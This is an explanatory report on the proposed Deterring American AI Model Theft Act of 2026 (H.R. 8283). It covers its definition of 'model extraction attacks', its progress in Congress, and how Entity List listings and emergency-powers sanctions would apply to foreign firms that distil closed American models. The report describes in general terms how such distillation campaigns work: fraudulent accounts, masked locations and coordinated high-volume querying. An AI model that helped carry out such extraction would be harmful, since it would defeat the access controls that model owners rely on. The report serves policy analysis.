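# Sanctions in the Huizenga bill on AI model copying: the Entity List and emergency economic powers

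## What is AI model copying, and what does the Huizenga bill propose?

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) is a bill in the US House of Representatives that would penalise foreign companies for copying the abilities of American AI models without the owners' permission. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026 with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, as cosponsor. The bill would have the government identify those doing the copying, chiefly in China and Russia, and publish their names. The government could then restrict what a named company can receive from the United States and freeze its property and dealings there. As of early December 2026, the bill is not law.

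The bill protects only "closed-source" models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. The owner of such a model keeps the underlying files private and lets customers use it through an app or a paid interface, under terms of service. Customers never hold the model itself, so anyone who wants to copy it has to work from its answers.

### Distillation

Distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model, the "teacher", many prompts in subjects where the developer's own model is weak, such as programming or mathematics. It collects the replies, discards the poor ones, and trains its own model, the "student", to give similar replies to similar prompts. This can save a lot of money, because much of the expense of a leading model goes into discovering what a good answer looks like, through experiments and human feedback, and training on the teacher's answers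 lets the developer benefit from some of that work.

Copying a model this way does not require breaking into a server, and the file of trained parameters, or weights, stays with its owner. The student model picks up behaviour, mostly in the areas the prompts covered. The bill's opening statement of purpose imprecisely lists model weights and architectures among the things that copying acquires, although a user who sends prompts and reads replies ordinarily obtains neither. The operative definition, which refers to a model's "capabilities", fits the practice better.

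AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has said distillation can be legitimate but objects when competitors use it to gain abilities far faster and more cheaply than they could develop them alone. Some firms sell distillation as a service to customers who want a model fitted to their needs. Companies that release open-weight models go further and invite reuse, since anyone can download and run them. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged in 2026 that it had built its latest product on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

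The owner's consent separates the permitted cases from the disputed ones. Owners of closed models can forbid customers to train other models on the outputs, and can bar users in certain countries. A developer may break the first rule using an account in its own name, or evade the second by disguising its location. Some descriptions of distillation conflate the technique with fraud. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), for example, describes it as something a company does "using false accounts". That is true of the campaigns that prompted the bill, but it leaves out legitimate uses and breaches of contract that involve no fraud.

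The bill calls the forbidden kind of copying a "model extraction attack" and relies heavily on the owner's terms of service to define it. Training that complies with those terms is not an attack, however many prompts it involves. In Taiwan, 何 (2026) reported in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that some experts worry private contracts are a poor basis for federal sanctions, since they differ between companies and can change often. These experts would prefer a test that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction.

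### The February disclosures and the White House memorandum

American suspicions of Chinese distillation go back at least to 2025, when the startup DeepSeek released a model that could compete with American ones at a fraction of the cost. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The complaints became much more specific in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities to improve their own models. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and its reply.

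In a letter to US lawmakers that month, OpenAI similarly accused China of "appropriating and repackaging American innovation". Google has also reported facing the threat, according to *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, a report by the Michigan radio station WIRX.

These companies are describing what their rivals did, and they stand to gain if Washington acts on their accounts. They are also the only ones who can see all the traffic. Anthropic's figures average under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy paying customer might also reach, so the volume on a typical account proves little and the case depends on how the accounts behaved together. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told O'Brien that finding unauthorised distillation among ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Chan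 thought the laboratories would do better if they shared information, and that the government could help them do so.

The White House adopted the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil leading American AI systems. He promised that the administration would share information with AI companies about the actors and their tactics, work with the companies to develop best practices for defence, and explore ways to hold the offenders to account. He also acknowledged that distillation has legitimate uses, including making open-weight models.

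China's embassy in Washington objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", and Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry.

The memorandum did not punish anyone. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), welcomed it as a first step but found three gaps. First, Kratsios had not connected distillation to the export controls on advanced chips, although a company needs chips to turn copied answers into a working model. Second, he had not dealt with Chinese companies that rent such chips in data centres abroad. Third, he had not specified which legal powers the government would use against offenders, or how it would enforce them. The Huizenga bill mainly addresses the third gap, by naming two such powers.

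Since then US agencies have made the accusation themselves. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). In November a joint report on Chinese AI models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had classified briefings as well as public research to draw on, so outsiders can check only part of the basis for that finding.

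### The two penalties

Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), which reported on a draft as the bill appeared, described it as prompting "consideration of sanctions". This is fair, because a finding that a company had copied a model would not automatically trigger either penalty.

The first penalty is being added to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports of US-controlled goods, software and technology need a licence. Advanced chips are the most important of these exports for an AI company. The End-User Review Committee, made up of several government departments, would have to vote on whether to add each company the government had identified.

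The second is blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (the emergency powers act). The president could freeze any of the company's property under US jurisdiction and bar US persons, broadly American citizens, residents and companies, from dealing with the company. The sanctions would cover payments, contracts and investments as well as exports, and the bill lets the president decide whether to impose them.

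Both penalties use existing legal mechanisms. Zhipu, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, is already on the Entity List. H.R. 8283 would add a procedure before the penalties, including an official assessment of who has carried out extraction attacks and who has knowingly supplied the accounts for them. Its deadlines would run from the day the bill becomes law. The bill would also create a public list of attackers, a confidential channel for model owners to report attacks voluntarily, and published guidance on detecting and preventing attacks.

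### The bill in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up Huizenga's bill within a week and approved it by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, the day before the White House memorandum. The bill was part of a package of export-control bills, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026). The Select Committee had released its own report the week before on how China obtains American chips and AI capabilities, by purchase and by fraud.

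The committee adopted a technical amendment from Huizenga, which IAPS describes, that moved the job of identifying the attackers and publishing their names from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce also runs the Entity List, so the same department would now gather the evidence and maintain the list on which offenders might be placed. The amendment also removed the phrase "acting through the Secretary of State" from the provision on blocking sanctions, so the later text names only the president.

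A unanimous committee vote does not by itself get a bill to the House floor, and in June Huizenga tried another route. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June, would have added the whole bill, with Commerce in the lead, to the end of the much larger H.R. 8800, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. *Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026) was the text of H.R. 8800 as the House Armed Services Committee had sent it forward. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century, so members often try to attach bills that might otherwise stall.

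The attempt seems to have failed at the next step. The House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, proposed a rule that let members offer only the amendments listed in its report. The floor list in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* runs to No. 320 and does not include the model-theft text. Huizenga's only entry, No. 166, concerns transfers of missile technology to Australia and Britain, the United States' partners in the AUKUS defence pact. No. 43 is missing from the list, which leaves slight doubt, but the House very probably never voted on the amendment.

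That is weak evidence of how much support the idea has. The numbering in the rule suggests that members submitted more than 1,300 amendments, of which the committee allowed about a quarter, and space, jurisdiction or timing can keep a proposal out as easily as opposition can. The committee's decision does matter for the text, so the House version of the defence bill almost certainly lacks the Huizenga proposal. The full House had passed that version by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version.

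There is no sign of a companion bill in the Senate. When IAPS proposed amendments in the spring, it discussed only the House text. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), published in October, describes a separate bill that would have the government write guidance on these attacks and bring companies together on cyber defence. Hansen was still urging the government to pass the Huizenga bill in mid-November. The two House committees reported a few days later, and their recommendations included a call to "impose costs on illicit extraction".

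The Huizenga text could still be included in the final defence bill, which leaders of the two chambers negotiate and which can contain material that neither chamber has voted on. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that three export-control bills needed to join the package on 3 December. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. These chips are a generation ahead of those that Washington now allows into China case by case. Faisal describes all three as chip-export bills, so H.R. 8283 is unlikely to be among them, though its text could still enter the package separately. Leaders expected to release the package within days. As of 5 December 2026, it is unconfirmed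 whether the final defence bill will include the Huizenga text, and the committee vote of 22 April is the furthest point that the bill is known to have reached.

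## Who could be penalised, and how would the government decide?

Both penalties in H.R. 8283 depend on an official finding that a particular company or person has attacked an American model or knowingly supplied accounts to users whom the model's owner bars. The bill's definitions determine who could face such a finding, and a few cross-references between its sections determine which penalty could follow. The definitions have hardly changed since the U.S. House of Representatives published the introduced text in April, and some of them fit together badly.

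### Attacks on closed models

The bill defines a "closed-source AI model" largely in the ordinary sense, as one whose owner keeps the weights private, sets the terms of use and controls the interface. The owner must not have "willingly" shared the weights, so a model presumably stays closed even if a thief publishes them. The owner must also be a US person, so copying a closed French model is not an attack under the bill. Training on the outputs of an American open-weight model is not an attack either, even if the model's licence forbids it.

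A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions that the owner has put in place;
- use "fraudulent, misrepresented, or unauthorized credentials";
- break terms of use that specifically prohibit customers from using the outputs to build or improve another model.

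A developer that uses a foreign internet address to hide its location and reach a model barred in its own country meets the first condition, and one that signs up under a false name meets the second. The third, breaking the terms of use, requires no deception. A customer with a verified account and a valid credit card commits an attack by training a model on the answers, if the terms specifically prohibit that. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts, would probably meet all three conditions.

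Whether an act counts as an attack depends on its purpose as well as its method. Someone in China who uses a false account to have ChatGPT draft a letter commits no attack, because the letter does not help to build another model. Other cases are less clear, because the bill sets no minimum number of prompts and does not define "extracting" or "capabilities". For example, an engineer might have Claude write some of the software for training a rival model. This helps to "develop" another model, but few people would call it extracting Claude's capabilities. Officials would have to decide whether it was an attack.

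Breaking into a server and stealing the weights seems to fall outside the definition, which mentions only "querying". Other laws cover such theft, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, doubts that these two laws could handle coordinated extraction on an industrial scale, and so supports a new statute.

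Model owners can see a customer's prompts but not what the customer does with the replies, so the bill lets officials infer the purpose from the circumstances. These include the volume, structure and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any match between the querying and the development timeline of another model. Officials may consider other circumstances too, and the bill does not specify how sure they must be. This approach suits distillation campaigns, in which a single account may look ordinary. But a company that tests an American model heavily before choosing a supplier may also send thousands of similar prompts from several accounts, and if it is developing its own model, the timing could match too.

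The bill excludes training that complies with the owner's terms, falls under a permitted exception, or has the owner's express authorisation, so it protects paying customers of distillation services.

Maldonado also worries that private contracts are a poor basis for federal sanctions, and adds that companies often prohibit conduct that poses little or no security risk. Maldonado, too, prefers a test that requires both account fraud and systematic extraction. That test would protect customers who break a rule without deceiving anyone, but it would also exempt a foreign company that copied a model on a huge scale through an account in its own name. The model's owner would presumably still regard that as theft.

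AI companies typically forbid customers to create competing models, but Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, question whether such terms are meaningful and point to many cases in which users regularly violate them. H.R. 8283 does not require the term to be enforceable in court, so a prohibition that an American company might struggle to uphold in a contract dispute could still support a finding that leads to a freeze on a foreign company's assets.

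### Who counts as an entity of concern

An entity of concern is always foreign, so the bill would not penalise an American start-up that distils a rival's model in breach of its terms. The term covers foreign persons and organisations that are located or headquartered in a "country of concern", have an ultimate parent company headquartered there, or operate under the direction or control of an entity there. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as possible targets, along with larger companies.

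Russia and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, are countries of concern from the start. The government can add others from Country Group D:5, the export rules' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes Iran and North Korea. The bill uses the list as it stood on 1 January 2026, so a country that came under an embargo later would not qualify. To add a country, the government must publish a notice in the Federal Register and designate the country under the bill's assessment of attacks.

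Under a separate clause, any foreign person or entity that "is conducting or attempting to conduct" a model extraction attack is an entity of concern, even if it has no connection with China or Russia. A developer in Paris or Dubai training on Claude's outputs in breach of the terms would qualify. Because the clause is in the present tense, it seems to miss a company outside the listed countries that has already stopped. It also seems to miss a company outside those countries that sells accounts but makes no attack itself. The power to add countries to the list would matter mainly for these two groups.

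The bill calls the sellers "fraudulent account network providers", defined as foreign entities that knowingly and intentionally create, sell, broker or otherwise provide access to accounts that let entities of concern get past an owner's location restrictions. The definition applies even if nobody uses the accounts for distillation. Since every foreign person located in China is an entity of concern, it covers someone who sells ChatGPT accounts to Chinese students for help with their essays. The bill exempts services that alter or transmit location information to help people in countries of concern use the internet for free expression. This protects an ordinary virtual private network provider, but not one that also sells the accounts.

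### The calendar and the public list

The table shows when the bill's deadlines would fall if it became law on 1 January 2027, a hypothetical date. It follows the amended bill, which assigns the work to the Commerce Department.

| Deadline | What must happen | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Day 180 | Commerce completes its assessment of attackers and account suppliers | 30 June 2027 |
| Day 210 | Commerce reports its findings to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, and publishes guidance on defending models | 30 July 2027 |
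| Day 210 | The End-User Review Committee votes on additions to the Entity List | 30 July 2027 |
| Annually for three years | Commerce sends Congress an updated report with any additional names | Until 2030 |

Commerce would carry out the assessment with the agencies on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which handles disagreements between departments over export licences. Besides naming attackers and suppliers, it would have to identify any government agencies in countries of concern that gave them material assistance. It would also have to describe the methods used, estimate the number of attempted attacks over the previous two calendar years, and assess the economic and security damage. Officials would have to consult outside experts, other businesses and any attacked companies willing to take part, but the bill does not require them to hear from the accused.

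The programme would be small by federal standards. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the reporting and information sharing would add work equivalent to five full-time employees and cost $35 million from 2026 to 2031. It also estimates that the export controls and sanctions would affect "very few additional people and entities".

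After completing the assessment, Commerce would "routinely" look for new attacks and for suppliers that facilitate them. The bill sets no interval or end date for this work.

Commerce must also publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List on its website for up to five years. The list gives information about individuals and entities of concern that the assessment, or later monitoring, finds to have "conducted or directed" attacks in the past year. Publication is the only consequence that follows automatically from a finding. Account suppliers make many of these campaigns possible, but the list includes them only if they also conduct or direct attacks. The list also excludes older attacks, so in the example, an assessment that ended in June 2027 would come too late to list anyone for the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, unless those campaigns had continued or resumed.

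It is unclear how much the public would learn about the evidence. Commerce cannot publish confidential information from a model's owner without the owner's permission, and the report to Congress must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. Maldonado expects the list to rely on disclosures from AI companies instead of independently verified evidence, fears that it could harm organisations wrongly named, and proposes a public summary of the evidence for each name. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) is more favourable, arguing that decisions on sanctions and the Entity List already rest on undisclosed records, and that a report to Congress with a public list would expose some of that work to scrutiny. This would help Congress much more than a company that wants to contest its inclusion, because the bill has no procedure for appeals or for correcting the list.

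### Two penalties with different triggers

Under section 5(a) of the bill, the End-User Review Committee must decide by majority vote, by day 210, whether to add to the Entity List entities that have conducted attacks, or facilitated them through account networks, "after the date of the completion of the assessment". By cross-reference, these are the entities identified under section 4(e), which covers routine monitoring of new attacks. The committee must also consider affiliates, which the section defines by ownership of at least 50 percent.

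Section 5(b), on blocking sanctions, also refers to section 4(e), but it adds section 4(b)(1), under which the assessment names entities that attacked American models "previously" or are still doing so. The president could therefore freeze the property of a company that copied a model years ago and then stopped, but the bill would not require a vote on adding that company to the Entity List. The difference is odd because blocking is generally the harsher penalty.

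The committee could easily have no names to consider at its first vote. If Commerce takes the full 180 days for its assessment, only 30 days remain before the vote is due. In that time, a company would have to carry out an attack, Commerce would have to identify it, and the committee would have to reach a decision. An earlier assessment would leave more time. Monitoring continues after the first vote, but the bill does not provide for another.

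Moonshot is one company the bill could affect. The White House accused it in July of distilling Fable to build its new Kimi K3, according to Johnson. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the alleged copying would predate the end of the assessment by most of a year. A finding against Moonshot could then support blocking sanctions under section 5(b), but would not by itself require a vote under section 5(a). Moonshot would come before the committee only if it attacked again, which is quite possible given that Anthropic had already accused it of copying Claude in February.

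Commentators have generally described the vote more broadly. According to Just Security, it covers "entities identified through the Section 4 process", which would include past attackers, and IAPS likewise expects the committee to vote on "identified entities". FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, says that the bill makes perpetrators "eligible" for both penalties. The Congressional Budget Office goes further and says that foreign entities that illicitly access American models "would be subject to" export controls and sanctions. That overstates both sections, because the bill requires only a vote on export controls and leaves sanctions to the president. None of these descriptions discusses the cross-reference to section 4(e), so they are weak evidence of what the cross-reference means.

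There are better arguments for the broad reading. Congress is unlikely to have set a deadline for a vote when there might be nobody to vote on, and the members who support the bill clearly have the companies already accused in mind. Section 4(e) also requires Commerce to look for "any material changes" in the other matters that the first assessment covered. New evidence about an old attack might count as such a change, and section 4(e) could then cover the past attacker.

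Even so, the narrow reading fits the words better. Section 4(e) describes attacks that occur after the assessment, and section 5(a) repeats the limit. The drafters cited both provisions when they wanted blocking to reach past and future conduct, and American courts usually presume that such differences within a statute are deliberate. The narrow reading could also give companies a reason to stop once the government has identified them. Just Security sees value in that kind of bargaining, although it attributes the leverage to the president's discretion over sanctions.

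No committee report that might explain this appears to be public. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records only that members adopted Huizenga's amendment by voice before the 43–0 vote. The text he offered to the U.S. House of Representatives in June, as an addition to the defence bill, left both triggers unchanged. Unless Congress changes the wording, past copiers will probably escape the compulsory vote. They could still be put on the Entity List, because the End-User Review Committee can already add companies under its existing rules, as it did with Zhipu.

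The triggers also differ on account suppliers. Section 4(b)(1) covers suppliers even if nobody used their accounts for an attack, while section 5(a) covers only those that facilitated one. A Shanghai company that sold accounts only for essay writing could in theory face blocking sanctions, but not the compulsory vote.

### From State to Commerce, and the remaining gaps

Huizenga's committee amendment gave State's work to Commerce. The introduced bill had divided the work awkwardly, with State completing the assessment and publishing the list while Commerce consulted the industry, reported to Congress and monitored new attacks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) also lets Commerce add countries of concern, and it removes State from the provision on blocking sanctions, which leaves the president free to choose another department. Some descriptions of the bill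 are out of date, including FDD Action's, which still named State as the lead at the end of June.

State keeps a role despite the change. The assessment must include a diplomatic strategy for working with allies, and Commerce would presumably rely on State for this because it is not Commerce's usual business. According to Just Security, State had begun such work by 24 April, when it told American diplomats to warn other governments about alleged extraction by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

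IAPS supports the bill but found four gaps in it, two of which could affect whether the government identifies the right parties. AI companies may hesitate to share evidence with one another because of antitrust and privacy law, and the bill doesn't address this. Its confidential channel runs from each company to Commerce, so a supplier that spreads its accounts across Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini might look minor to each model's owner. Companies already cooperate to some extent through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security information would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but cautious company lawyers will limit it until the government issues clear guidance.

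The bill also does not expressly allow Commerce to share what it learns with other parts of the government. IAPS considers such sharing necessary for decisions on sanctions, because officials outside Commerce may need the same evidence. It proposes a rule that would allow Commerce to share the information confidentially.

The other two gaps concern what happens to offenders. The bill does not stop federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes an existing ban on the Defense Department's use of AI from DeepSeek and from Chinese companies generally, with waivers for purposes such as research, so this gap mainly concerns civilian agencies. The bill also does not treat an extraction attack as trade secret theft. IAPS wants Congress to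 add this so that the government could more easily use a third set of sanctions, under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022.

It also considers annual updates for three years too infrequent and too brief, given the pace of model development, and recommends updates at least annually for five years. The continuing monitoring weakens this criticism, but Congress might not learn the findings without a report.

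### Three invented cases

Suppose a laboratory in Shenzhen opens 500 accounts under false names and hides its location. Between November 2026 and March 2027 it sends an American model two million programming prompts, and in April it releases a programming model trained on the replies. The laboratory is an entity of concern because it is in China. Its false names and hidden location make the extraction an attack, and the coordinated accounts, narrow subject and release date are evidence of its purpose. If Commerce identified the laboratory in an assessment completed on 30 June 2027, it would go on the public list and the president could block its property. However, if the laboratory had stopped the extraction in March, the Entity List vote would probably not cover it. A new campaign in early July would bring the laboratory before the committee if Commerce discovered the campaign in time.

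A broker in Singapore that knowingly rents accounts to customers in China fits the definition of a fraudulent account network provider, which applies to "any foreign entity". But the first assessment identifies only providers that are *entities of concern*, and Singapore is not a country of concern. If a Chinese parent company owns the broker, its location makes no difference, and the president could block its property even if its customers never distilled anything. An independent broker probably does not operate under its Chinese customers' "direction or control", and it conducts no attack itself, so blocking sanctions seem not to apply.

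The independent broker could still face the Entity List vote. Section 5(a) refers simply to "entities", and the monitoring under section 4(e) covers suppliers whether or not they are entities of concern. The broker would go before the committee if its accounts facilitated an attack after the assessment ended. IAPS recommends changing "entities" in section 5(a) to "entities of concern", as a minor correction for consistency. Read literally, that change would exclude the broker from the vote as well, so it would face neither penalty. A better correction would add account suppliers to the definition of an entity of concern.

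Finally, suppose a doctoral student in Munich sends a million prompts to an American model under her own name, and the owner has given her written permission to train a small research model on the answers. This is not an attack, even if the volume looks suspicious, because the exclusion covers use that the owner has expressly authorised.

Her position would be weaker without the letter. Suppose the owner's standard terms allowed such research when she began, but the company then banned all training on its outputs, and she missed the notice and continued for another week. That week's work would meet the definition of an attack even though she had deceived nobody, and she would be an entity of concern while it lasted. Maldonado recommends explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing, which could cover her. It is hard to imagine the president freezing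 a student's bank account over this, or the committee voting to restrict exports to her. But the bill would require Commerce to publish her name if it identified her as an attacker while she was still doing the work.

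## How does the Entity List work, and what would the bill add?

The End-User Review Committee can already put a foreign company on the Entity List for copying an American AI model, even if the copying has stopped. H.R. 8283 would require the committee to vote on certain companies by a fixed date, but would not expand its power to list them. How much this requirement would change depends on how companies get listed now.

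### From a proposal to a listing

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the government to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten US national security or foreign policy and to restrict exports to them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sets out the procedure in a regulation, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*.

Any department on the committee can start a listing by proposing a company. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all the members agree to wait. An AI company that believes a rival has copied its model cannot propose a listing itself, so it would have to persuade one of the departments to do so.

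The test that would matter most for a model copier is in section 744.11 of the export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A criminal court would require much stronger proof. Records of coordinated accounts like those Anthropic described in February might be enough for the committee, if Anthropic shared them.

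Section 744.11 gives five examples of such activities, including support for terrorism, certain dealings in weapons, and obstruction of American officials who check where exported goods have gone. Copying an AI model is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. Officials could argue that extraction undermines the controls on chips or that it strengthens China's armed forces. The second argument resembles Commerce's reason for listing Zhipu in January 2025.

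A majority vote is enough to add a company. If each department casts one vote, a majority is three, whether or not the Treasury takes part. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. A proposal also moves up this chain if the departments cannot reach a majority in time.

The company has no formal role in this process. Commerce can amend the Entity List without advance notice or public comment, so a company may first learn of its listing from the Federal Register. Once the decision is final, Commerce can publish the new entry without asking the other departments again, but the regulation sets no deadline for publication. The committee can also decide to notify individual suppliers by letter that they need a licence to deal with a particular company. The letter binds only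 the suppliers that receive it.

### What needs a licence

When a company is on the Entity List, suppliers must get a licence before sending covered items in any transaction where the company is the buyer, recipient, intermediary or end user. The listing does not forbid the company itself to do anything in particular. Each entry specifies which items it covers and how officials will treat licence applications.

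Many entries cover everything subject to the export rules, a much wider category than advanced technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, it includes all items in the United States and all US-origin items wherever they are. Under such an entry, a supplier in Ohio would need a licence to ship the listed company a desk chair. Exporters generally can't use the exceptions that normally let them send some goods without a licence.

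The export rules do not cover published information or software, so a listed laboratory could still download American research papers, open-source code and, almost certainly, the weights of American open-weight models.

When a supplier applies for a license, the review policy is "generally a presumption of denial" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), meaning that officials will refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Some entries instead provide for case-by-case review, for all items or for particular kinds, so two companies on the list can face quite different restrictions. H.R. 8283 doesn't specify which items or which review policy would apply to a model copier, so the committee would choose both.

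### Foreign-made goods

The export rules also apply to goods made abroad if they contain enough controlled American content. Broadly, content is controlled if it would itself need a licence for the country where the goods are going. For most destinations, including China and Russia, the rules apply if controlled content makes up more than 25 percent of the item's value, but for a few heavily restricted countries, such as Iran and North Korea, they apply above 10 percent.

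Suppose a German manufacturer sells a $200,000 testing instrument to a listed laboratory in Shenzhen, and the laboratory's entry covers all items subject to the export rules. The manufacturer needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up $60,000 of the instrument's value, or 30 percent, but at $40,000, or 20 percent, it doesn't need one unless another rule applies.

The export rules cover some goods no matter how small the American share of their value. The most relevant case is a foreign-made computer that exceeds a set level of performance, contains certain controlled American chips, and is going to one of a group of countries that includes China.

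A foreign-made item can also come under the rules even if it has no American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* cover items that are the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, and items from a factory whose equipment is such a product. A chip made in Taiwan can be covered because of the software used to design it or the machines used to make it. Most of the FDP rules apply only to particular goods going to particular countries.

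The committee can widen this coverage for an individual company by attaching a numbered footnote to its entry. Foreign suppliers may then need a licence for items that they could otherwise have sold to the company freely. Four footnotes do this:

- **Footnote 1** dates from May 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) created it for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and its foreign affiliates. It covers foreign-made products of certain American electronics, computing and telecommunications technology. Suppliers can still use the ordinary licence exceptions if they meet the conditions.
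- **Footnote 3** applies to entities connected with the Russian and Belarusian armed forces.
- **Footnote 4** applies mainly to Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing and advanced chips.
- **Footnote 5** dates from December 2024 and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It covers foreign-made equipment for manufacturing chips.

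Footnote 4 would matter most to an AI laboratory, because it covers many foreign-made chips that are not powerful enough to fall under the general controls on China. An ordinary listing would not restrict those chips unless they were already subject to the export rules. The bill does not mention footnotes, so a vote to list a copier could result in a listing with or without footnote 4.

### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent tests

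A listed company may try to use a subsidiary to buy what it cannot buy itself. Commerce traditionally applied a listing only to the entity it named, so a legally separate subsidiary was free to trade unless it had its own entry. A supplier still needed a licence if it knew its goods would go on to the listed parent, but suppliers often cannot tell whether they will.

The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, changed this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2025) summary, Entity List restrictions apply automatically under the rule to any entity in which listed entities own at least 50 percent, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate". Listed owners' holdings are added together, so the rule covers a company in which one listed entity holds 30 percent and another holds 25 percent.

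Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed laboratory owns half of a holding company, the rule restricts the holding company and counts that company's own stakes in full. A data-centre operator half-owned by the holding company would therefore be restricted too, although the laboratory's economic share in it is only a quarter.

Footnotes also pass to affiliates. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* notes that the stricter rules on foreign-made goods apply even if only one of the owners has a footnote. For example, the rules could apply to an affiliate owned 10 percent by a footnoted company and 45 percent by another listed company. The committee could exempt particular affiliates, according to the National Law Review.

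The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks. Commerce suspended it for one year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. This restored the older practice, which Maberry, Dombek and colleagues (2025) call the "legally distinct" test in *Not Your Usual Monday*. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule would return automatically at the end of the year unless Commerce took further action.

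On 5 November 2026, with four days to spare, Commerce filed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason for extending it by only two months, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. The rule is not in force as of 5 December 2026 and will presumably return in January unless Commerce intervenes again. It could return in a different form, because Commerce has yet to consider the public comments on the original version.

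Section 5(a) of H.R. 8283 has its own 50 percent test, which would apply whether or not the Affiliates Rule remains suspended. The committee would have to vote on each identified company and on its affiliates, defined by ownership of at least 50 percent "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly". The wording resembles that of the Affiliates Rule, but its effect would be weaker because an affiliate would face restrictions only if the committee voted to add it and Commerce published the entry.

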